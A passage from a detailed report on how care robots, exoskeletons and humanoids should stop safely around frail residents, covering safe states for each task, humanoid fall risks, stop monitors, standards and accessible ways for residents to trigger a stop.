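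When neither the bed nor the chair is available, for example because the chair has rolled away and a caregiver is lying injured beside the bed, the floor is the nearest support. Lowering the resident there removes the fall hazard and the pressure of the sling, but the resident will need another lift to get up.

Designers can mostly prevent the failure in the dead-battery column. The robot should not leave phase 2 unless it has enough charge to complete the transfer and come back. The Guldmann hoist beeps when someone presses a button while the battery is critically low, but a beep is easy to ignore when a resident urgently needs the toilet. A robot could block lifting instead, as long as it never blocks lowering.

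### Feeding

Freezing is usually enough while the fork is on its way to the resident's mouth, but once the fork is inside, the resident needs it taken out. In *Active Robot-Assisted Feeding with a General-Purpose Mobile Manipulator*, Park, Hoshi and colleagues (2019) describe a two-armed PR2 robot that places the tip of the utensil about 4 cm inside the mouth. If the robot froze there, the resident could not close their mouth, and a cough could drive their teeth or palate against the utensil.

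While this robot's arm is working, the user's whole screen becomes a stop button. Pressing it returns the arm to where it began the current step, keeping the spoon level so that nothing spills. A loud, unexpected sound also makes the arm retract. A separate button cuts power to the motors, and springs then keep the arms from descending rapidly. If the spoon is in the user's mouth, pressing the screen takes it out, but cutting the power leaves it there while the arm slowly sinks.

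In tests with eight people with motor impairments, the team made the robot's automatic fault detector less sensitive to avoid false alarms, and an experimenter stood ready with a stop button. The study therefore provides little evidence about how reliably the robot would retract by itself.

If a resident coughs with the utensil in their mouth, the arm should first yield to their movements, then pull the utensil straight out, far enough for them to lean forward. It should not offer another bite until they ask for one. If they are choking, the arm should fold away to the side so a caregiver has room to reach them.

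Some neurological conditions make people clamp their jaws on whatever touches their teeth, and pulling a metal fork through their clenched teeth could injure them. The robot's arm should go slack and wait for the jaw to open. A flexible silicone spoon, one of the five utensils on the PR2, makes the wait less dangerous.

### Dressing

Suppose a robot is pulling a cardigan sleeve up a resident's arm and the fabric catches at her elbow. If the robot freezes, the sleeve holds her arm in the air and she cannot lower it. If she has had a stroke, her shoulder may hurt badly in that position. If the robot loses power and its arm sinks, it drags her arm down. When the resident is standing with one foot in a trouser leg, either failure can make her fall, which is a good reason to dress people sitting down.

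The robot should stop pulling and move its gripper a few centimetres back towards the snag to slacken the fabric. It should then open the gripper before moving away. The cardigan stays half on, which does no harm.

Some grippers stay closed when the power fails so that they don't drop what they are carrying. This is useful when a robot is carrying a glass of water, but not when it is pulling a sleeve onto someone's arm. A dressing robot needs a gripper that a caregiver can open by hand, or a clip that gives way under a strong pull, like the weak point in Jenamani and colleagues' fork holder.

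### Walking support

A robotic walking frame can hurt a resident when it stops, either by locking its wheels or by letting them roll freely. If the wheels lock, the resident's upper body keeps moving forward over the handles. If the motors lose torque on a ramp, the frame rolls away and takes the resident with it. ROBOTIS's *Emergency Stop Button* (2026) describes a mobile robot whose emergency stop halts the drive motors but keeps their torque on, so that the robot does not slide on slopes.

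The frame's braking rate also matters. At a slow walk of 0.6 m/s, braking at 2 m/s² stops the frame within 9 cm, in the middle of a step. Braking at 0.3 m/s² takes 2 seconds and 60 cm, which gives the resident time to put both feet down. At the top of a staircase, however, there may not be 60 cm left. The robot therefore has to slow down before it gets there, so that it can stop short of the stairs without jolting the resident.

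A resident is safe when they are sitting, or standing still with something solid to hold. A robotic walking frame should slow over a step or two, lock its wheels once it has stopped, and keep the handles firm until someone brings a chair.

A support that hangs from the ceiling can also lift a person after stopping their fall. *A Dual-Motor Actuator for Ceiling Robots with High Force and High Speed* (2024) describes a robot that takes 150 newtons, about the weight of 15 kg, off a person's legs as they walk. In one trial, the person sat down, stood up, walked a few steps and acted out a fall. The robot detected the fall and stopped the descent with a brake and its lifting motor. It then raised the person back to the height where it had detected the fall, and could carry them from there. This abort procedure ends with the person fully supported, but a resident who faints may fall differently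 from someone acting.

### Exoskeletons

Exoskeleton makers disagree about what the joints should do when the power fails. *Risk management and regulations for lower limb medical exoskeletons* (2017) compares devices on the market. In a ReWalk, the wearer's weight slowly turns the motors and the wearer sinks into a sitting position. The maker calls this a "graceful collapse". In an Indego, the knees lock and the hips swing freely, so the wearer can remain standing.

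Sinking works well if there is a chair or a helper behind the wearer, but otherwise the wearer ends up on the floor. Locked knees help someone who is standing still with crutches, but are less help to someone in mid-step, whose upper body can fold forward at the unlocked hips. According to the review, it is still unclear how effectively these devices deal with falls.

It is better for an exoskeleton to keep its power on long enough for the wearer to sit down. The ReWalk has a second battery that provides at least 15 more minutes of walking, and the device buzzes every 10 seconds when the charge is low. If a leg hits an obstacle, the device alerts the wearer and moves the leg back to a standing position. *Hybrid FES-robot cooperative control of ambulatory gait rehabilitation exoskeleton* describes a similar sequence on the Kinesis exoskeleton. When the knee exceeds its set range, the controller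 locks the motor shaft and then moves the knee to a default safe position. Kinesis also has a mechanical button that cuts power to the whole system, and pressing it would prevent the controller from moving the knee to that position.

Exoskeleton wearers who start to fall have little chance of saving themselves. *Safety Assessment of Rehabilitation Robots* points out that their gait is already impaired, and that the device adds weight to their legs and disturbs their contact with the ground. Researchers often use an overhead tether for this reason. In one study summarised by *Gait speed using powered robotic exoskeletons after spinal cord injury*, programming errors in the exoskeleton caused three falls. The tether caught all three, but a resident at home would not have had one.

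Some exoskeletons balance themselves without crutches. *Bioinspired Postural Controllers for a Locked-Ankle Exoskeleton Targeting Complete SCI Users* warns that such a device has no stable position, so any failure causes a fall, as with balancing robots. The paper suggests fitting an airbag or duplicating the critical parts so that the machine keeps working despite a fault. None of the three stop categories solves this problem, because they all end with the machine motionless.

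### Bathing

A resident on a bath lift may have water below them, and an emergency lowering device can only lower them. If the lift fails when the resident's chest is at the waterline, using the device puts them in deeper. If the lift fails at the bottom, the device can't raise them, so they stay in the tub while the water cools. The resident is safe on a dry seat beside the bath or, failing that, in an empty tub with a towel around them. The abort procedure should therefore turn off the water and open the drain before moving the resident.

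When a robot holding a shower head stops, it has to shut off the water as well as stop its arm. If the arm freezes while the water runs, the spray can chill or scald one patch of skin. A spring-loaded valve that closes when it loses power would shut off the water in both a stop and a power cut. Wet skin is slippery, so a robot should not try to shift its grip on a wet resident.

Bedroom equipment may not be suitable for use around a bath. Joerns states that its Hoyer Elara ceiling lift is not intended for use near a bath, shower or pool. ISO sets specific safety requirements for bathtub hoists in a separate chapter.

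### Safe states compared

| Task | Danger of freezing | Danger of cutting power | Safe state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifting and transfer | Resident hangs in the sling; pressure on the skin | Arms sag and the resident slides out; brakes may hold them captive | Full weight on a bed, chair or, at worst, the floor |
| Feeding | Utensil stays in the mouth during a cough or bite | Arm sinks with the utensil between the teeth | Utensil out of the mouth, with room to lean forward |
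| Dressing | Sleeve holds the limb in a painful position | Falling arm drags the limb; gripper may stay shut | Fabric slack and released, resident seated |
| Walking support | Locked wheels pitch the resident forward | Support rolls away or stops bearing weight | Seated, or standing still with a firm hold |
| Exoskeleton | Joints lock in mid-step | Joints give way under load | Seated, with the device unloaded |
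| Bathing | Resident gets cold; water keeps running | Seat may sink into the water | On a dry seat, or in an empty tub, and covered |

### Freeze, go limp or back away

The same conflict arises on a smaller scale when a robot touches someone by accident. It can freeze, go limp, retrace its path, or move away from the force it measures. Škerlj and Haddadin programmed five such reactions for their robot arm. One freezes the arm, and another, which they call zero-G, makes it limp except for holding up its own weight. A third lets the arm drift in the direction in which someone pushes it. The last two retract, either by shifting the joints or by moving the hand in a straight line:

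x<sub>target</sub> = x<sub>contact</sub> − γ × f/|f|

Here x<sub>contact</sub> is the position of the hand when the arm detects contact, f is the measured contact force, taken in the direction the arm presses, and γ is the retreat distance, set at 9 cm. The hand keeps its orientation so it does not tip whatever it is holding.

They tested the zero-G reaction by driving the arm into a rigid surface 30 times at 0.09 to 0.26 m/s. The arm reacted when the force exceeded 15 newtons and relieved it in 0.122 seconds on average, though the first peak was still far above 15 newtons. The relief time is encouraging for trapped hands, because the permitted force on a hand halves only after half a second. But a rigid surface does not pull away, twist or grab the arm as a person would. The team also reported no measurements of the retracting reactions.

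Freezing was tested separately by driving single joints towards the limits of their range. The arm stopped softly, like a spring, and each joint travelled a further 0.082 radians on average. That moves a point half a metre from the joint by about 4 cm, so a soft freeze near a resident's face needs a few centimetres of clearance.

Going limp works well against clamping, unless the arm is carrying something that must not drop. The zero-G controller balances only the weight in its model, so if the robot is supporting a resident's leg, the leg drops. The controller also needs power, so it does not help when the battery dies.

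Retracing the path is useful because the space was free a moment ago. Park and colleagues' robot does a simple version of this when it returns to its starting position. However, a caregiver may have leaned in to help and now be standing where the arm was. Moving away from the force is quicker and needs no record of the path, but it depends on measuring the force correctly. If the arm presses on a person in two places at once, the forces can partly cancel, and the computed direction may be wrong.

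Retracting is dangerous whenever something connects the robot to the person, such as a fork the person is biting, a sleeve, an oxygen tube, hair, or the resident's hand clutching the robot's arm for balance. A robot bearing someone's weight must not retract until something else is supporting them. A faulty force sensor can also trigger an unnecessary retraction. If the Washington arm had retracted instead of halting whenever its sensor lost connection, it could have jerked the utensil.

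The right reaction changes during a task, so designers should assign a reaction to each phase. A feeding arm could freeze over the plate, retract as it approaches the mouth, and yield once the utensil is inside. The arm that Škerlj and Haddadin programmed switches reactions fast enough for this, but knowing which phase the task has reached is harder.

Once the hazard has passed, their arm also resumes work when someone pushes it with more than 10 newtons. In a care home, this feature would need the same caution as Doosan's push-to-resume setting.

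### Should the robot finish the movement first?

Published proposals for a graduated stop start from this problem. Eide and Holt (2026), in *ARC-2*, describe a scheme for supervising autonomous robots after they enter service. They argue that withdrawing a robot's permission to act is different from physically stopping it, and that doing so halfway through a transfer from bed to wheelchair may cause the very harm that supervision should prevent. Their protocol has six steps:

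1. The robot switches to a restricted fallback mode.
2. It slows down and keeps only as much autonomy as the current movement needs.
3. It completes the movement to a safe intermediate state, for example by returning the patient to a supported position.
4. It asks a qualified person to take over.
5. If nobody does so within a set time, it makes a category 1 or category 2 stop.
6. For a collision, an excessive force or a sudden exit from its permitted area, it may make a category 0 stop at once, whatever the task.

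One objection to letting a robot finish its movement before it stops is that the caregiver may have pressed the button because the movement itself is wrong. A strap may be twisted under the resident's neck, or the robot may have mistaken a table for the chair. In either case, each extra second adds to the harm, and the same faulty software decides when the resident is safe. People who press a red button and see the robot carry on may also stop trusting the button and unplug the robot instead.

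Eide and Holt's first five steps are for slower problems, such as a monitoring system finding that the robot's performance has drifted since its certification, and do not replace the emergency stop. If nothing is going wrong at that moment, setting the resident down first adds little risk. The robot also does not have to finish its original task before stopping. It can lower the resident to the nearest support in a short, rehearsed movement, which simpler software can carry out without the learned policy.

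Patient hoists are a better model for the red button. The red strap on the Guldmann hoist stops it immediately, and the caregiver then decides whether lowering is safe. This works whenever the resident can tolerate the halted position for a minute or two, as in a sling, but not when the resident is mid-step or has their face near the waterline, because stopping there is dangerous. In those cases the robot should go straight to its abort procedure, and designers should tell caregivers in advance what they will see when they press the button.

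The abort procedure still needs limits on time and distance. Lowering someone by 30 cm at an assumed 3 cm/s takes 10 seconds, so a robot still moving after 15 seconds has probably gone wrong and should halt and hold. Eide and Holt set no such limits. They have no data from robots in service and invite practitioners to supply timings for particular tasks.

Their sixth step also needs to change before anyone uses it for lifting. A category 0 stop is tolerable on a hoist whose drive holds without power. But if a robot that lifts with jointed arms bumps the bed rail, the same stop could make it drop the resident. Whenever the robot bears a person's weight, its emergency stop should keep holding them, with a manual release for when that fails.

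## How do you stop a humanoid that falls over without power?

A humanoid that balances on two legs needs power even to stand still, because its motors constantly correct its posture and it falls when they stop. Unlike a hoist, which leaves a resident suspended when its battery runs out, a humanoid with a flat battery can fall on her.

Prather and Keller (2025), in *A Pathway Study for Future Humanoid Standards*, present the findings of a study group at IEEE, a professional association of engineers. The average humanoid in their data is 163 cm tall and weighs 66 kg. If its centre of mass drops by 0.8 m, the fall releases about 520 joules, as much as a 20 kg sack dropped from 2.6 m. The study group warns that a failed humanoid could trap anyone or anything underneath it, including pets, toddlers and elderly people. Brakes can hold the joints of an arm on a fixed base, but a humanoid with locked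 joints can still topple because it is standing on two small feet, or on one if it was walking.

### Why a halt depends on the step

A humanoid can slow down quickly when both feet are on the floor because it has a broad base to push against. Mid-step, it has only one foot down, and its body is already moving towards where the other foot will land. If it freezes then, it is likely to topple, so it has to finish the step first.

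Engineers calculate where the foot must go using the capture point, the place where a robot can put its foot and come to rest. In the simplest model, which treats the robot as a single mass at a constant height, this is

x<sub>c</sub> = x + v√(h/g)

Here x is the position of the centre of mass, v is its speed, h is its height above the floor, and g is the acceleration due to gravity. If the centre of mass is 0.9 m up and moving at 0.5 m/s, the capture point is 15 cm ahead of it. If the standing foot reaches only 10 cm ahead, the robot needs another step. At 0.2 m/s the capture point is 6 cm ahead, and the robot could stop on its standing foot. The same applies sideways, where a foot is much narrower.

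Ding, Cui and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* that designers must base safety distances on a stop in mid-step, which takes longest. They also warn that stopping too hard can tip the robot over. A humanoid's balance therefore limits how hard it can brake, while a factory arm is usually limited only by its mechanics. A resident holding on to the robot would lower that limit further, because she can pull in any direction at any time.

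### The Siemens test cell

Ding and colleagues at Siemens built a conventional factory safety system around a humanoid to find out which part of the system nobody can yet certify. The robot, a Unitree G1, carried a one-inch cube between two workstations in a 3 by 1.5 metre space. A conveyor closed off most of the space, and a light curtain, a row of light beams that detects anyone crossing it, guarded the open side. When someone broke the beams or pressed the emergency stop, a safety controller sent a stop command to the robot by radio.

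For comparison, the researchers used Siemens's reference design for an ordinary emergency stop. It ends in two contactors, heavy-duty switches that disconnect the motors. The contactors have about 1.45 × 10⁻⁹ dangerous failures per hour, or one in roughly 690 million hours. The whole chain, including the button and the safety controller, has 7.35 × 10⁻⁹ dangerous failures per hour, which meets performance level e.

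The humanoid cell has no contactors, because cutting the power would make the robot fall. Software on the robot's own computer receives the stop command and signals the balance controller to bring the robot to a standstill. The computer is ordinary commercial hardware without a safety rating, and nobody has established a failure rate for the balance controller. The complete chain therefore has no established failure rate either, however reliable the light curtain and the button are. Ding and colleagues call this the "fail-passive gap".

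They did establish how long each part of the stop takes.

| Part of the stop | Time |
|---|---|
| Light curtain detects a person | 11 ms |
| Input module passes on the signal | 4–10 ms |
| Safety controller runs its program | 15–40 ms |
| Radio link delivers the command | 30–39 ms, with a cut-off at 192 ms |
| Software on the robot receives it | 5–20 ms |
| Robot comes to a balanced halt | 300–1,000 ms |

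The researchers put the worst-case total at about 1.1 seconds, nearly all of it the time the robot takes to halt. That total assumes the radio link's normal delay. If a message takes the full 192 milliseconds that the system tolerates, the total is closer to 1.3 seconds. Even in 1.1 seconds, a person walking at the 1.6 m/s that ISO 13855 assumes covers 1.76 m, which is more than the depth of the test cell. The distance the robot travels in that time adds to this.

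The study's main practical result is that the robot came to a balanced standstill every time it lost communication. The researchers switched off the wireless access point, disconnected its antenna, unplugged its network cable and stopped the safety controller, three times each. In all twelve trials the robot detected the loss and stopped within 0.5 to 1.3 seconds. The Washington feeding arm uses the same watchdog principle, and these trials show that a humanoid can use it without falling. Twelve trials are a small sample, though. A stop that failed 22 per cent of the time would pass all twelve about one time in twenty. Ruling out a failure rate of 1 per cent with the same 95 per cent confidence would take 299 successes in a row.

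These trials also interrupted only the command to stop. The battery, sensors and balance controller, which keep the robot upright, worked throughout. Ding and colleagues have not measured how the controller responds to its own faults. They leave other measurements to a later study, including the stopping distance at different speeds, the number of needless stops and how many lost radio messages the system can tolerate. Their plan also includes 20 to 30 trials each of people stepping in while the robot walks, picks up the cube or puts it down, but they do not report separate results for these.

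The type of stop is uncertain too. The researchers tentatively compare it to a category 1 stop, but it seems closer to category 2 because the robot needs its motors on to keep standing. They add that an interruption may leave the object in the robot's hands in an undefined state. This is a minor problem with a one-inch cube, but it could injure someone in a care home, where the robot might be holding a cup of hot tea or a resident's forearm.

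### Predicting whether a stop will succeed

A humanoid could avoid some of these problems if it could predict when a stop would fail. In *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots*, Sun, Pan and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network to estimate this while the robot works. Three of the Siemens researchers also worked on this project.

When someone triggers a stop, a fallback controller takes over and brings the robot to a fixed posture, standing with both feet on the ground and both arms raised beside the body. The monitor estimates the probability that this will work from the robot's current state x:

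V(x) = Pr(the robot reaches the posture within the time limit, without a fall, a forbidden collision or an overextended joint)

If the estimate falls below a chosen threshold, the robot can stop early, before it gets into a worse position.

To train the monitor, the researchers recorded the robot fetching and delivering an object, then replayed moments from these recordings in a simulator and triggered the stop at each one to see whether it succeeded or failed. Of 12,564 moments sampled evenly from the task, 28.7 per cent led to a failed stop. The risky moments clustered where the robot picked up or put down the object, and most failures were collisions of the upper body rather than falls. The fallback controller raises the arms without accounting for the surroundings, so an arm can hit anything beside it.

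That may be the paper's most important finding for care work, because a care robot would be closest to a resident when picking up and putting down. A stop that raises the arms could strike her face or pull away the support under her back, even if the robot keeps its balance. A care humanoid would need different fallback postures for different tasks, and a new monitor for each.

Simulating stops takes a lot of computation, so the researchers concentrated the simulations on the kinds of moments the monitor had previously misclassified. With 7,339 examples, the monitor detected 87.9 per cent of the moments when a stop would fail. When the moments were sampled evenly, it needed 12,564 examples to reach 89.2 per cent.

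A stricter setting catches more of the dangerous moments but also raises more false alarms, as these simulation results show.

| Setting | Dangerous moments recognised | Safe moments recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Strictest | 99.4% | 62.1% |
| Strict | 96.5% | 88.3% |
| Middle | 94.1% | 93.6% |
| Most permissive | 81.5% | 98.9% |

At the strictest setting, the monitor wrongly flags 38 per cent of safe moments. A robot that stopped each time would hardly finish anything, and a resident waiting for a drink would have to put up with the interruptions.

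Sun and colleagues then tested the monitor on five new recordings from a real G1. It correctly classified 94.1 per cent of the dangerous moments and 70 per cent of the safe ones. The only labelling method the paper describes uses simulated stops, so this result mainly shows how well the monitor's classifications match the simulator's on data from a real robot. It does not show how often the real robot would have fallen or hit something.

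Increasing the floor friction in the simulator also reduced the share of dangerous moments that the monitor recognised, from 88.8 to 74.7 per cent. A robot that stops abruptly on a grippy floor can tip over the edge of its feet instead of sliding slightly. Care homes often choose slip-resistant floors, so a monitor trained on a smooth factory floor could miss many more failures there.

### Why a probability is not a certificate

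Sun and colleagues argue that recognising more than 99 per cent of the dangerous moments satisfies safety integrity level 2 (SIL 2), a grade on a scale similar to performance levels. That figure matches the SIL 2 limit for safety functions that a machine needs no more than about once a year, which may fail in up to one of every hundred cases. For functions in frequent or constant use, SIL 2 instead requires fewer than one dangerous failure per million hours.

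The difference is large for a monitor that runs all the time. Suppose a robot gets into ten situations an hour from which it could not stop safely, and the monitor misses 0.6 per cent of them. The monitor then misses one every 16 or 17 hours. Most misses would do no harm, because nobody needs a stop at that moment, but the rate is still far above one in a million hours.

The percentages also hold only for situations like the ones in the test. A contactor repeats one simple action, so engineers can estimate its failure rate from how long such parts last. But a neural network can make the same error every time the robot walks on a new floor, carries a heavier load or has its arm grabbed by a resident. Certification also depends on how engineers developed the software, how the system detects its own faults and what hardware it runs on.

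Ding and colleagues are more cautious, although three of them helped to write the other paper. They expect such monitors to reduce the remaining risk but not to supply the evidence that certification requires, which is the sounder position. A monitor could signal a robot to slow down or widen its stance before it reaches for something. That would be useful even without a certificate, as long as nobody relies on the monitor as the only protection.

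### Wheels, kneeling, lighter bodies and distance

As a starting point for future standards, the IEEE study group sketches a scale for what a robot does after an emergency stop, a fault or a loss of power. The last column here applies the scale to care.

| Level | What the robot does | Beside a resident |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Cuts all power | May collapse onto her |
| 1 | Applies its brakes | May topple in one piece |
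| 2 | Curls up, whatever is around it | Covers less floor, but folding limbs could trap her |
| 3 | Checks its surroundings and moves to a safe state | Could set her down first, if it perceives the situation correctly |
| 4 | Works only in postures from which a collapse would miss people | Difficult when the robot has to lean over a bed |

A variant of level 3 keeps enough power in the joints to finish the movement after the main supply fails. The scale rates each robot by its best behaviour, but a care home also needs to know its worst, because a robot rated level 3 may still drop to level 0 when its computer crashes.

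The simplest way to avoid the problem is to put the humanoid's upper body on a wide wheeled base that stays upright without power, as Lenz and colleagues did. The arms can still sag, and a heavy load held far in front can still tip the robot. Some wheeled robots balance on two wheels, however, and fall as readily as a biped when they lose power. Stairs make wheels impractical in many private houses, but most care homes already have level floors and lifts for residents in wheelchairs, so legs would add risk there with little benefit.

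A legged robot could kneel or crouch to lower its centre of mass when it has to stop. A robot resting on both shins may stay upright after the power goes off, which would make the posture fail-passive, whereas the standing posture used by Sun and colleagues needs constant power. Kneeling takes time, clear floor and a working balance controller, so the robot would need a reserve battery and a rule against kneeling where a resident's feet might be. Researchers have also taught humanoids to fall in a controlled way, but the work that Ding and colleagues cite aims to limit damage to the robot.

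Lighter robots do less harm when they fall. A 30 kg humanoid whose centre of mass drops the same 0.8 m releases about 235 joules, less than half as much as the average model. Padding and flexible joints can spread the impact, but the study group found that nearly all current humanoids have shells of metal, carbon fibre or hard plastic, and it names only two makers, 1X and Clone, as exceptions. But a light robot is a poor choice for lifting people, because a resident who weighs more can easily pull it over.

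Keeping people at a distance protects them regardless of how the robot falls. The study group describes a zone around the robot with a radius equal to its height, extended in the direction it is moving. If a person enters, the robot puts both feet down and stays almost still. For a robot of average height, the zone would be about 3.3 m across, which would fill many bedrooms. Such a zone could work for a humanoid that does laundry or carries supplies at night, but not for one that dresses people or helps them out of bed. Until someone can certify an active stop, it makes sense to leave hands-on care to robots with stable bases.

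### What the standards cover

The study group considers support for elderly and disabled people one of the highest-stakes uses of humanoids and calls for ISO standards written for care robots. It notes that helping an elderly person out of bed goes beyond the current standard for robots that work alongside people.

More broadly, the group wants standard balance tests in which a robot is pushed, carries loads, walks on uneven ground, recovers from a fall and hands objects to people. It also wants measures of stability that a robot can track while it works, so that it can react before it loses its balance. Safety standards would then set minimum results for each kind of workplace. The group accepts that failures per hour do not describe balance well, because a robot can fall without any part breaking. It points to self-driving cars, where engineers also examine whether a system that works as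 designed can cope with the situations it meets. The group does not want missing standards to block all use of humanoids around people in the meantime.

ISO is writing a safety standard for robots that need active control to stay upright, *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots* (ISO 25785-1). By mid-2026, it had reached the stage where the responsible committee comments on a draft. Work began in July 2025 on a three-year schedule, according to *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built* (2026) by Novanta, a company that takes part in the working group. That schedule would put publication in mid-2028. The document should also become a European standard, according to the project entry from Germany's standards body, DIN, *Safety requirements for industrial mobile robots with actively controlled stability*.

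The new standard will not cover homes. ISO limits it to workplaces that exclude the public or restrict public access, and lists household, medical and rehabilitation robots among the exclusions. A humanoid working in a care home's locked laundry might qualify, but one in a resident's room would not. For excluded uses, ISO refers readers to other standards such as ISO 13482. The study group found that ISO 13482 requires designers to minimise the risk of a robot overturning but does not cover robots that balance themselves or take steps, so the rules are least specific in the settings with the frailest people.

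### Humanoids for the home

Several companies nevertheless want to put humanoids in homes. The American company Figure AI announced in early 2025 that it was speeding up its move into households. Mike Kalil's *‘Skull-Cracking Force’*, a blog post about Figure AI, lists Tesla, 1X Technologies, Sunday Robotics and Tangible Robots as competitors.

Anyone considering such a robot for a resident should ask the maker what the stop button does to the motors, how long the robot takes to stop mid-step, and what happens if the battery dies or the computer crashes. A demonstration of the robot standing still after a button press covers only some of these points. The maker should also be able to show the robot stopping while it holds something, and explain how a caregiver working alone could move a 66 kg machine off a person.

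Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025) reports that Robert Gruendel, Figure's former head of product safety, sued the company in a federal court in California on 21 November 2025. He alleges that Figure dismissed him days after he raised safety concerns with its executives.

According to Gizmodo's *You Must Read This Riveting Whistleblower Lawsuit About Allegedly Dangerous Robots*, Gruendel claims that he tried to get an emergency stop button added to protect employees working near the robots, and that Figure cooperated at first but then largely abandoned the effort. The law firm DDG's summary of the complaint adds that he had urged Figure to maintain a certified emergency stop. He also alleges that a malfunctioning robot punched a refrigerator next to an employee and left a quarter-inch-deep gash in its steel door. In impact tests, he claims,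 the robot produced more than twice the force needed to fracture an adult's skull.

Figure denies the claims. A spokesperson told CNBC that Gruendel was dismissed for poor performance and that the company would prove his allegations false in court. Kalil wrote that Figure had not yet filed a response with the court. These reports do not include any findings by a judge or jury.

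## Who can press the button, and what if the person being helped cannot?

Most emergency stops suit someone who can stand and reach the robot. Care-O-bot 4 has buttons on its torso, and Stretch has one on its head. A resident in bed cannot reach these buttons when the robot is across the room, and many residents could not press one even if the robot were beside them.

Designers can give the resident another way to stop the robot, give the button to somebody else, or do both. The first option is difficult because the care task often occupies the part of the body the resident would use to stop the robot.

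| Way to stop | What it needs | Where the task gets in the way |
|---|---|---|
| Accessibility switch | One reliable movement | Lifting: a switch fixed to the wheelchair stays behind |
| Touch screen | A hand or a pointing device | Dressing: the robot is holding the arm |
| Mouth joystick | Lips and breath | Feeding and tooth brushing |
| Head gesture | Neck movement | Feeding and shaving |
| Gaze | A clear line between eyes and tracker | Face washing |
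| Muscle signals | Sensors on the skin | Bathing |
| Wearable button | A hand, and the habit of wearing it | Bathing, if the resident takes it off |
| Voice | A free mouth and a fairly quiet room | Feeding and showering |

### Switches and screens

The accessibility button that stops the Washington feeding arm has a headphone-style plug. Many other switches for people with limited movement use the same plug, so a resident who cannot press a button by hand could use one that responds to a foot, a cheek or a puff of breath. The cable avoids radio faults, but somebody has to position the switch before every meal.

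The stop button on Park and colleagues' 2019 feeding robot fills the screen, so people don't have to aim, whether they control the pointer with a finger, a head tracker or an eye tracker. One man who used this robot to feed himself at home has quadriplegia and cannot speak, so he could not have used a spoken stop.

A click on an on-screen pause button has to pass through a browser, a network and a server before it reaches the robot, and any of them can fail. Nanavati and colleagues saw a sign-in page on a phone cover the feeding app eight times during one man's meal. Two of those times, the arm was carrying out an action, and the app cancelled it because the app was no longer in front. Cancelling was the right response because the diner could no longer see the pause button.

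Eye trackers can also fail when the user is worried about an approaching fork, because looking at the fork may take the pointer off the screen. The arm can block the tracker's view of the eyes, just as the utensil and the robot's other hand partly hid the face from the camera on Park and colleagues' robot.

The man in the Washington home trial clicks his mouth joystick by sucking air through a straw. He cannot do this while talking, and doing it while chewing could make him choke. When the fork was at his lips, he had to move his head around it to reach the joystick. Jenamani and colleagues offer head gestures as well as a web page and physical buttons. A head gesture leaves the mouth free, but shaking the head could push the face into a fork held at the lips.

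A resident can carry a wearable or wireless button everywhere, but its battery runs down, its radio link can drop out, and a resident with dementia may take it off or forget what it is for. In two of the six campus meals described below, the feeding arm's wireless force sensor lost its connection, and researchers lifted the backpack containing the router off the floor to improve the signal. A wireless stop button could lose its connection in the same way, and the robot would then have to halt at each dropout or risk missing a real press.

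### Stopping by relaxing

In the 2026 trial *Bimanual High-Density EMG Control for In-Home Mobile Manipulation by Users with Quadriplegia*, the resident wears a fabric sleeve with 128 electrodes on each forearm. The electrodes pick up the faint signals that still reach his paralysed muscles when he tries to move his wrist. A neural network sorts these signals into gestures, each with its own robot command. The robot receives a command only when at least six of the last eleven classifications agree, which takes 240 to 440 milliseconds.

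This arrangement lets the resident stop the robot without a button. The robot moves while he holds a gesture and stops when he relaxes, and the software treats any unclear signal as rest. Under the same voting rule, the robot should detect that he has relaxed after roughly a quarter of a second, which is faster than most people can reach a switch. The method would work less well for a resident with muscle spasms, since a spasm could register as a command to keep going.

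In the second week, the network classified 90.9 per cent of the test signals correctly for the left arm, with five gestures, and 98.0 per cent for the right arm, with three. The researchers had started with five gestures on the right too, but accuracy was only 76.6 per cent. The voting and smoothing reduced the false positive rate from 4.2 to 0.1 per cent on the left and from 8.3 to 0.5 per cent on the right.

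To keep the system this accurate, the researchers typically retrained the network twice a day, mostly because a sleeve had slipped. On a day when the resident had not slept, he seemed to miss several cues to make a gesture. A carer would have to notice such changes and know how to respond.

The resident could also switch gesture control on and off by voice, but the researchers have not yet systematically tested how reliable the voice commands are. In one task, the robot left the bedroom and drove down a hallway to fetch a drink from the kitchen while the resident followed it on camera. A caregiver at his bedside could not have reached the stop button on the robot's head. Park and colleagues' older interface is cruder, but it gives users an explicit stop on whatever device they already use.

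### Saying "stop"

A spoken stop needs no hands and no equipment within reach. The published accuracy figures look excellent, but they rest on very few trials.

*Architecting Large Action Models for Human-in-the-Loop Intelligent Robots* (2025) describes a laboratory arm that halts when someone says "stop". In the recognition test, three speakers each said the word once, and the system recognised it every time. A recogniser that missed 63 per cent of stops would still pass three trials about one time in twenty. The arm took 1.41 seconds on average to stop after the spoken command, during which it would travel about 14 cm at 0.1 m/s. The person also needs time to notice the danger before speaking.

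*Instructing Hierarchical Tasks to Robots by Verbal Commands* (2023) reports a larger test with a single speaker, whose first language was not English. The system recognised "stop robot" and "stop execution" in all ten attempts at each, both in quiet and with background noise like that of a busy restaurant. It recognised "open tool" in only seven of ten attempts in the noise, so the choice of words matters. Even with no misses in twenty stop commands in noise, the true miss rate could be as high as 14 per cent, and results from one speaker do not show how well the system would recognise people whose speech has been altered by a stroke or Parkinson's disease.

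In *Design recommendations based on speech analysis for disability-friendly interfaces* (2023), Vigouroux, Vella and colleagues asked seven people with various disabilities to control household equipment through Amazon's voice assistant. Success varied with the type of disability. Some errors came from noise or unclear speech, and others from people pausing within a command or speaking before the assistant was listening.

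*VoicePilot* (2024) tested a speech interface for the Obi feeding robot. Users said "Hey Obi", waited for a beep and then gave their command. Some spoke too soon, and the system missed their first few words. A one-word command such as "stop" could be lost entirely. A spoken stop should therefore work without a wake word, even though this makes false alarms more likely.

In the Washington trials, voice control worked poorly during meals. The man who relied on it had to finish chewing, which took about 30 seconds per bite, and then wait for a pause in the conversation before he could give a command. After one bite, the arm stayed in front of his face for about two minutes while he chatted, until he sent it away. The phone also once registered a number he mentioned in conversation as a button press.

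Releasing the stop by voice is riskier still. The laboratory arm stays stopped until somebody says "okay". A carer who asks "Are you okay?" could release it by accident, and so could the resident by answering. Neither would be the deliberate reset that ISO 13850 requires. A spoken stop is a useful addition to a physical one, but the release should be a separate action that nobody would perform by accident.

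### Six meals on campus

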